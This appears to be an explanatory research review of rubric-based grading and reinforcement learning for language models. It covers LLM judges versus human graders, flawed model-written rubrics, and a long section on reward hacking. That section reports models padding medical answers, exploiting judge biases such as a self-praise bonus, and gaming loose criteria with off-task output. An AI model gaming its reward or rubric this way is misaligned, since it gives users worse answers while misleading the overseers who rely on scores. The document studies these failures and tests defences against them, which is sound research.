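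Giving an LLM judge official criteria doesn't guarantee a sensible grade. Candidates for Poland's public procurement appeals board must write a judgment in their exam, and researchers submitted three written by AI models. An LLM judge, given the exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, scored them between 85 and 90 out of 100. The committee scored them between 8 and 37 and failed all three for *cardinal errors*, which are mistakes serious enough to fail an answer by themselves.

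The judge may have missed the errors, or it may have detected them but not treated them as decisive. A rule that fails any answer with a cardinal error would help only in the second case. Nagl points out that nobody tested such a rule on these judgments, and that examiners disagree about which errors are cardinal. Three judgments are too few to show how often this happens.

Human graders also disagree widely. In one German study, 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 practice exams using a model solution but no point scheme. The highest and lowest grades for the same exam differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale. In another study, the spread was 5.25 points without a grading scheme and 2.94 with one.

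An LLM judge can agree with lawyers' majority verdict more often than the lawyers agree with one another, even if it is no more accurate than they are. On a benchmark of legal research, LLM judges from three companies agreed with the attorneys' majority verdict at a kappa of 0.71 to 0.73, while the attorneys agreed with one another at 0.64. But a majority verdict is easier to match than one person's. If three attorneys and an LLM judge are each right on 80% of yes-or-no criteria, and their errors are independent, the judge will agree with any one attorney 68% of the time and with the attorneys' majority 74% of the time.

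Rubrics also work poorly for answers that take a different but defensible route. Suppose question A is worth four points and its answer determines whether step B, worth six, arises. A candidate who has good reasons for answering A differently from the rubric never reaches B. A perfect answer on that route gets only four points if it is marked out of ten, but it gets full marks for much less work if it is marked out of four. Neither total is obviously fair, so the examiner has to choose a rule for such cases. Nagl found no study that had checked whether an automatic grader of legal answers handles alternative routes correctly.

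Human graders can also reasonably disagree about the same answer. In a study of Thai bar exams, three examiners split over a point the grading rules didn't cover. Of 26 LLM judges, 22 gave scores in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the minority's defensible reading.

### Sections of research papers

For written style, choosing what to leave out can matter as much as covering the right points. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a report from Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed one section from published papers and had AI models write a replacement of about the same length. They then asked LLM judges whether the replacement or the original was better.

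When the judges compared the two versions without a rubric, they preferred the model's in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which models wrote and judged. The researchers then had GPT-5.6 write instructions for generating a rubric for each paper. With the resulting rubrics, the model's version scored higher every time.

In a smaller experiment, the first rubrics were specific but rewarded the wrong thing. They listed the claims, methods and results a section should mention, and models did well by restating material from the whole paper, producing what the report calls a "mini-paper". The human authors lost points because they had deliberately left much of that material out.

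Li and colleagues then changed how the rubrics were made, using 52 sections from 13 papers. A model repeatedly rewrote the instructions for generating rubrics to raise the human originals' scores relative to those of the AI versions. It was told to do this "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". On papers not used in the rewriting, the average human score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 and the average AI score fell from 7.6 to 2.7.

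The new criteria rewarded concise sections that served their specific purpose and included only carefully selected material. They were also much less specific to the particular paper, and they worked better, whereas in Dhole's medical test more specific criteria helped. A list of facts is useful when leaving one out could harm a patient, but it is a poor guide to judging an introduction, because experienced authors leave most of the facts for later.

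The higher human scores don't prove that the new criteria measure quality, since the process was designed to make human writing score higher. A habit typical of AI writing would also separate the two groups on new papers, even if it didn't make the writing worse. The researchers later refitted the criteria twice, each time against a model they had trained on the earlier criteria. Eight of the ten AI writers tested scored above the human originals on the second set of criteria, but none did on the third. Criteria fitted to expert writing may therefore expose the faults of one model and miss those of others.

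Human readers have barely tested the result. In a blind comparison, the Meta researchers read sections written for their own papers by the model before and after training, and preferred the trained model's version 16 times out of 18. This suggests that the fitted criteria captured something these readers valued, but the comparison didn't include the human originals. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports that one of the researchers, Jason Weston, claimed to have "solved the AI slop problem". By its count, the evidence at the time included only 38 human judgments, these 18 and another 20 on stories.

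### Korean school essays

People can also write a rubric that favors AI writing. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) analyzed scores for six essays by Korean school students and 24 by four AI models. Three undergraduates studying Korean language and literature scored every essay on 16 criteria worth a total of 100 points. The AI essays averaged 71.79 and the students' essays 53.44.

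Correct spelling and a suitably formal style accounted for 44.7% of that gap. The AI essays got full marks for spelling in all 72 ratings and for style in 70. But the students' essays had the highest average scores for creative content and natural Korean phrasing, and tied for the highest on creative expression.

The weights helped the AI essays. Half of the 100 points were for expression, compared with 10 of 45 in the national framework the readers had drawn on. The AI essays still led under the other weightings Park and Han tried, so the weights alone don't explain the result.

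The readers agreed much less about creativity and natural phrasing than about the total score. Dropping the three criteria that cover them might make the rubric more reliable, but it would widen the AI lead from 18.35 points to 23.34. AI writing may do best on the criteria that people apply most consistently, as it did on spelling here.

The study included only two student essays for each school level. The readers had also seen which essays in an earlier batch came from AI, and had used what they noticed to help write the rubric. While scoring the new essays, they recorded a guess about who had written each one, and those guesses may have influenced their scores.

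### Criteria written by models and by people

Specialists' time is expensive. Nagl reports that each question and its rubric in one Chinese legal benchmark took about three hours of expert time to write. Developers therefore often let the AI judge write its own rubric, but the results have been much worse than with human-written criteria.

*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on RubricBench, a set of paired answers chosen because superficial features tend to mislead judges. The table shows how often each judge picked the answer people preferred.

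| Judge | No rubric | Rubric written by the judge | Rubric written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.2% | 59.0% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.9% | 60.1% | not given |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.1% | 60.3% | not given |

A stronger judge didn't write noticeably more useful criteria. On safety questions, GPT-OSS-120B's own rubrics lowered its accuracy from 60.0% to 48.8%, while human-written rubrics raised it to 92.5%.

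Sun and colleagues think that models describe good answers in general, using criteria such as clarity and completeness, which both answers in a difficult pair may meet. People more often name what separates the two, such as a missing safety warning. To test this, the researchers took about 36,000 pairs of answers from another collection, where people had already chosen the better one, and had a model propose criteria that would tell them apart. A program then learned which criteria to use for a new question and how much weight to give each.

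With six of these criteria per question, GPT-OSS-120B was right 82.8% of the time, almost as often as with the human rubrics. So a model can supply useful criteria if it has learned from people's choices. The criteria may not explain all of this accuracy, because the judge also compared the answers side by side on each criterion and used the learned weights. On safety questions, the learned criteria reached 83.8% but still trailed the human rubrics. Sun and colleagues suggest that human rubrics still capture rare, high-stakes distinctions better, such as when a model should refuse.

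Other studies also find that examples help models write rubrics. In Dhole's experiments, a model wrote rubrics for HealthBench questions, and a judge used them to score physicians' answers. Those scores correlated at 0.43 with the scores from the physicians' rubrics. Showing the model 20 of the physicians' rubrics for similar questions raised the correlation to 0.55 but made the new rubrics more repetitive. Nagl cites an essay-scoring study in which rubrics that a model refined using human-scored essays did as well as detailed rubrics written by people.

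Model-written rubrics can also fail in a much simpler way, by subtracting points for good behavior. For the question about labor at a rural health post, the model without examples wrote ten criteria. Five add points for good advice, such as recommending a transfer. The other five subtract points, but they also describe good behavior, such as that the answer "does not downplay the urgency" of complications. An answer that meets all ten gains 17 points and loses 17, so it scores zero.

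This mistake may have been common. Under rubrics written without examples, the physicians' answers averaged slightly below zero, compared with 37% under the physicians' own rubrics. Under rubrics written with examples, they averaged about 40%, although the new rubric for the labor question still contained one such mistake. A developer could catch the mistake by scoring one good answer with the rubric before using it.

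## Criteria used as a training target

A flawed rubric does more damage in training than in grading. A rubric that subtracts points for good advice produces misleading grades, but a model trained on it also learns to leave that advice out. Training on rubrics has made models better at following instructions and answering medical questions. But in several experiments from 2026, models learned to score higher on their rubrics while giving worse answers, and the remedies tested so far recover only part of the loss.

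### One training step

The usual *rubric reward* is the same weighted sum that developers use for grading:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $s_k$ is the LLM judge's mark for criterion $k$ (1 or 0), and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3.

Suppose a rubric has one criterion of each kind, and a model writes four answers to the same question.

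| Answer | Criteria met | Reward | Compared with the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Essential and important | 0.85 | +1.41 |
| B | Essential only | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | Important and optional | 0.50 | 0 |
| D | Optional only | 0.15 | −1.41 |

The last column is the answer's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The training program adjusts the model to make answers like A more likely and answers like D less likely. B and C get the same reward even though C misses the essential criterion, so this step does not favor B over C. The program repeats the process with new questions for hundreds of steps. Gunjal and colleagues used 16 answers per question.

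When a model is trained on groups of answers to the same prompt, it learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same reward. Scoring answers on several criteria makes this less likely than giving each a single pass-or-fail verdict. If a model succeeds 10% of the time and makes eight attempts, all eight fail 43% of the time. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reword questions for a search system. Rewards differed within 44% of groups when the researchers combined graded criteria with a graded search score, compared with 6.5% under a pass-or-fail reward. The model trained with the graded reward also found up to 6% more of the right documents.

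Another reason to judge criteria separately, according to *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), is that a holistic verdict can't show which criterion caused it. But this advantage disappears if the criterion scores are combined into a weighted sum before the model learns from them, because the model still receives only one number.

### Early gains

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and science questions. In one experiment, they trained it on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. The table shows how the model's score depended on what the judge was given during training.

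| What the judge had | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

In every row, the judge gave one overall score from 1 to 10. It used the rubrics as a guide to what to look for, but no formula combined the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues also tried the weighted sum, which did somewhat worse overall. A fixed list of general criteria did worse than rubrics written for each question.

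HealthBench grades answers with rubrics, so it favors models trained on them. In their main comparison, the researchers also graded the HealthBench answers with GPT-4o-mini, the same judge they had used in training. GPQA-Diamond avoids both problems because it is a set of multiple-choice science questions with an answer key. On it, models trained with rubrics scored up to 7% higher than models trained with a judge's direct scores.

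In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared checklists with *reward models*, which learn from people's choices to give each response a single score. They had a model write a checklist for each of 130,000 instructions and a judge score pairs of responses on every item. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer the response with the higher total.

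Training with checklists raised the model's score from 78.1% to 84.1% on InFoBench, which measures how many of an instruction's requirements a response meets. Training with two leading reward models raised it to 82.0% and 83.5%. Training with the same judge but no checklists lowered it to 76.1%, so the checklists accounted for the improvement. Checklists were the only method that helped on all five benchmarks. However, one of the reward models did much better than checklists on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation, where fewer requirements are explicit.

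The researchers also saw early on that some models trained on the checklists wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. To prevent this, the researchers added to every checklist a requirement that the response address the request directly.

### Higher rubric scores, worse medical answers

*Reward hacking* means raising a measured score while the quality it stands for stays the same or gets worse. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found this in a small model they had trained on about 12,500 medical questions. Their strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with a panel of three leading models on 92% of criteria.

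The panel then compared the trained model's answers with those of the untrained model. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 2.91 lower for conciseness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for factual correctness.

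No clinician read these answers, so the result depends on LLM judges. These judges tend to favor long answers, but here they preferred the shorter ones, so a bias toward length can't explain the reversal.

**Judges that give credit wrongly.** To measure the training judge's errors, Mahmoud and colleagues kept the rubric fixed and had the panel recheck each criterion the model had newly gained credit for. When they trained with a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the new medical credits early in training and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the panel rejected 15% to 21% throughout. Some of the HealthBench gain that Gunjal and colleagues reported may therefore reflect GPT-4o-mini's mistakes.

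Both judges made the same kinds of error in similar proportions. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it implied something the criterion required it to state, or when it merely covered the same topic.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added flaws to the judge, such as a bonus for answers that praised themselves, and showed that these flaws can cause reward hacking. Models learned to exploit the added flaw in six of eight experiments. A model trained with an unaltered judge scored 47.4 on HealthBench, compared with 36.1 for one trained with the self-praise bonus and 42.8 for the untrained model. Models tended to discover a flaw sooner when the rewarded habit already appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones.

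**Rubrics that leave things out.** In the rubrics, 90.2% of the weight was for including something and only 8.6% was for avoiding a fault or for verified correctness, so a perfect judge would not have solved the problem. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault-avoidance and correctness criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

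People can list the facts an answer should mention much more easily than all the ways it could be misleading or bloated. Some criteria for what an answer should include are also very easy to meet. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that rewards advising the user to consult a healthcare provider, which a model can meet by adding the same sentence to every answer.

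### How easy points can outweigh a missed decision

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, published in September 2026, reports tests of trained models against criteria left out of training. It defines *coverage* as a model's HealthBench score on the criteria for each conversation, and *appropriateness* as its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, one of which is whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in text.

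Training a 4-billion-parameter model on rubrics raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The model's answers became four times as long. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote a 10,900-character answer that failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

The researchers blame the weighted sum. A model can earn as many points for reminding a patient to drink water as for getting an urgent decision right, though the reminder is much easier. It can therefore make up the points for a missed decision by adding advice nobody asked for. To test this explanation, the researchers trained models on the same criteria with different rewards.

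| Reward during training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score from a judge who reads all the criteria | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

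The last row is the researchers' proposed method, which divides the criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding what to do next. An answer gets credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in that group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care.

A judge's overall score worked about as well as this more elaborate method, which fits the earlier finding by Gunjal and colleagues. In hiring and admissions, by contrast, formulas did at least as well as experts who combined the information themselves. But nobody in those studies rewrote the applicants' records to raise the formula's score. A model trained to raise a summed score can exploit the fact that strengths on some criteria offset failures on others.

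Changing the aggregation rule recovered less than 40% of the lost appropriateness, so the weighted sum explains only part of the loss. In science, training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 11.2 points. Regrouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 of those points, while regrouping and rewriting them recovered 7.5. This supports Mahmoud and colleagues' argument that the wording and coverage of criteria also matter. The untrained model's score is itself a debatable target, because that model gave cautious answers that missed most of what the detailed rubrics required.

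Training with a weighted sum doesn't always make answers worse. On writing tasks, it raised appropriateness by 16 points, and judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model. The researchers don't know why, but they suggest that the model may work new material into the text instead of adding it at the end.

### Vetoes and penalties

A veto does the same job in training as the gate that fails any discharge letter with a wrong dose. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, add veto criteria during training whenever they catch the model exploiting the rubric. For example, a user asked for a sports broadcast script, and the rubric asked only whether the answer was "a script". The model wrote Python code. The new criterion requires a broadcast script, and an answer that fails it gets no reward at all:

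$$R_{\text{veto}} = R \times \prod_{j} v_j$$

where $v_j$ is 1 if the answer passes veto criterion $j$ and 0 if it fails.

Vetoes worked better than adding the same kind of criteria to the average. On InfoBench, a model trained with the original rubric scored 81.2, compared with 80.8 when the new criteria were averaged in and 82.9 when they were used as vetoes. The method also depends on the judge recognizing exploitation correctly. Leading models agreed with 95.2% of the judge's decisions when it had a good reference answer, but with only 65.3% when it didn't.

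With a fixed rubric, the model's win rate against GPT-4.1's answers peaked around step 100 and then declined. Adding two general warnings against gaming the rubric delayed the decline until about step 220. With the full *CARE* method, which also sharpens vague criteria during training, the win rate was still rising at step 300.

Some developers give veto power only to essential criteria. In *HealthCraft* (2026), a training environment for emergency medicine, missing one safety-critical criterion reduces the reward to zero. Models often met 10 of 11 criteria and still scored zero. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the score is also zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two.

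Strict rules cause a problem in training that they don't cause in grading. If every answer in a group scores zero, the model has nothing to learn from. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* required an answer to meet all the criteria at once, about two thirds of the groups received identical rewards.

Penalties can also become targets. *RLVP* (2026) reports that training on penalties alone reduced task success to zero in every run, because a model can avoid penalties by doing nothing. The method in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) cancels any positive preference reward for an image that exploits a known loophole. It gives no extra reward to other images, so that avoiding the loophole doesn't become a new target.

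### Changing or repairing the rubric

A model can also exploit a rubric more easily if the same criteria apply at every training step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained models with a random 30% to 50% of the criteria removed at each step. They graded the results with both the training judge and a stronger one. When no criteria were removed, the training judge's score for medical answers climbed to 72%, while the stronger judge's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell.

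For the largest model, removing half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training by about 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. But this only slowed the decline. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the change. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the model's answers did worse in medicine than leaving the rubric alone, perhaps because it put more pressure on the criteria that the model was learning to exploit.

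Developers can look for loopholes in a rubric before training starts. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes bad answers that meet every criterion, a second confirms that they are bad, and a third rewrites the rubric to catch the fault. In one example, an answer correctly named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia. It got full marks because the original rubric checked only the name of the capital.

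The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the unrepaired ones and 74.0% for the best competing method. They also gave the best training results in 13 of 15 comparisons. The repaired rubrics were barely longer, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them. But the researchers didn't track whether models eventually found new loopholes.

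Chen and colleagues describe other ways to limit hacking, including training a specialized judge on human labels and combining the rubric with tests that run the model's code.

### Checks outside the reward

Developers also need to know when to stop training, and the training judge's score is a poor guide. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the weaker judge's score kept rising until the end of training, even after the panel's score had peaked.

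The paper proposes a check that needs no judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in front of it, and a program calculates how probable those same answers are for the model with and without the rubric. If training is working, the model should need the rubric less, so the difference between the two probabilities should shrink. Over a training run, this measure correlated between 0.91 and 0.97 with the panel's rubric score, and its best point came within 100 steps of the panel's.

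However, the check can't detect what the rubric leaves out. With the strong judge, the measure kept improving until training ended, yet the panel without a rubric preferred the untrained medical model. To detect that problem, people or strong judges need to compare some answers without seeing the rubric.

### Goodhart's law and pay for measured work

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it for control. *Goodhart's law* now refers to the general idea that a measure becomes less reliable when people make it a target.

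*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), explains how this can happen when a job has several parts. Suppose a worker divides their time between two tasks that are equally tiring per hour, and the employer can measure only one of them. If the employer pays a bonus for the measured task, only time spent on that task earns extra money, so the worker has an incentive to spend all their time on it. If the employer needs both tasks done, and the worker will do some work without a bonus, a fixed wage can be better than any bonus, even when the employer can measure one task perfectly.

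In 2004 the British government began scoring general practices on 146 criteria, each worth a number of points, and paying them for every point. This is very close to a rubric reward. Campbell, Reeves and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Pay for Performance on the Quality of Primary Care in England*, followed 42 practices before and after the change. Care for asthma and diabetes at first improved faster than before. By 2007 the improvement had slowed, and the aspects of care that earned no payment had worsened for patients with asthma or heart disease. Patients also became less likely to see the same doctor each time.

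The scheme applied to the whole country, so the study had no comparison group, and other changes could have contributed. The practices did not abandon unpaid work altogether. Doctors have professional standards and other reasons to care for patients. Nothing similar protects an unmeasured quality when a model is trained, unless the developer adds a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the clinical experiments, such a penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop most of the learning. Like Holmström and Milgrom's fixed wage, a penalty that strong protects the unmeasured work by giving up the incentive.

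### Why a grading rubric can be too thin for training

A rubric can be accurate because of patterns in the answers people normally write. Suppose half the answers in a set are good, and 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones meet a criterion. An answer that meets it then has an 82% chance of being good. If a model learns to meet the criterion in 90% of bad answers too, that chance falls to 50%, and the criterion no longer helps distinguish good answers from bad ones, even though the criterion and the judge are the same as before.

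A grading rubric can also leave out faults that are rare in ordinary work. Few people would answer a request for a sports broadcast script with Python code, so the rubric's writer has no reason to prohibit it. A model that tries many answers may find that such an answer scores well, and the reward then makes it common. Training can also damage qualities that nobody has put into words. Spangher and colleagues found that these qualities make up a large part of what readers prefer in some fields.

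A grade depends on the whole answer, but training depends on how each small change to an answer affects the reward. In the clinical study, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measured how the reward changed.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Rewritten groups with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
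| Remove the most important advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about 1 point. Under the weighted sum, removing the most important advice changed the reward no more than rewording did, while mentioning one more item raised it by several times as much. The same rubric might still rank a careful doctor's answer above a careless one's, because the careful doctor would probably do better on many criteria. A developer can make these edits before training and revise the rubric if the rewards move in the wrong direction.
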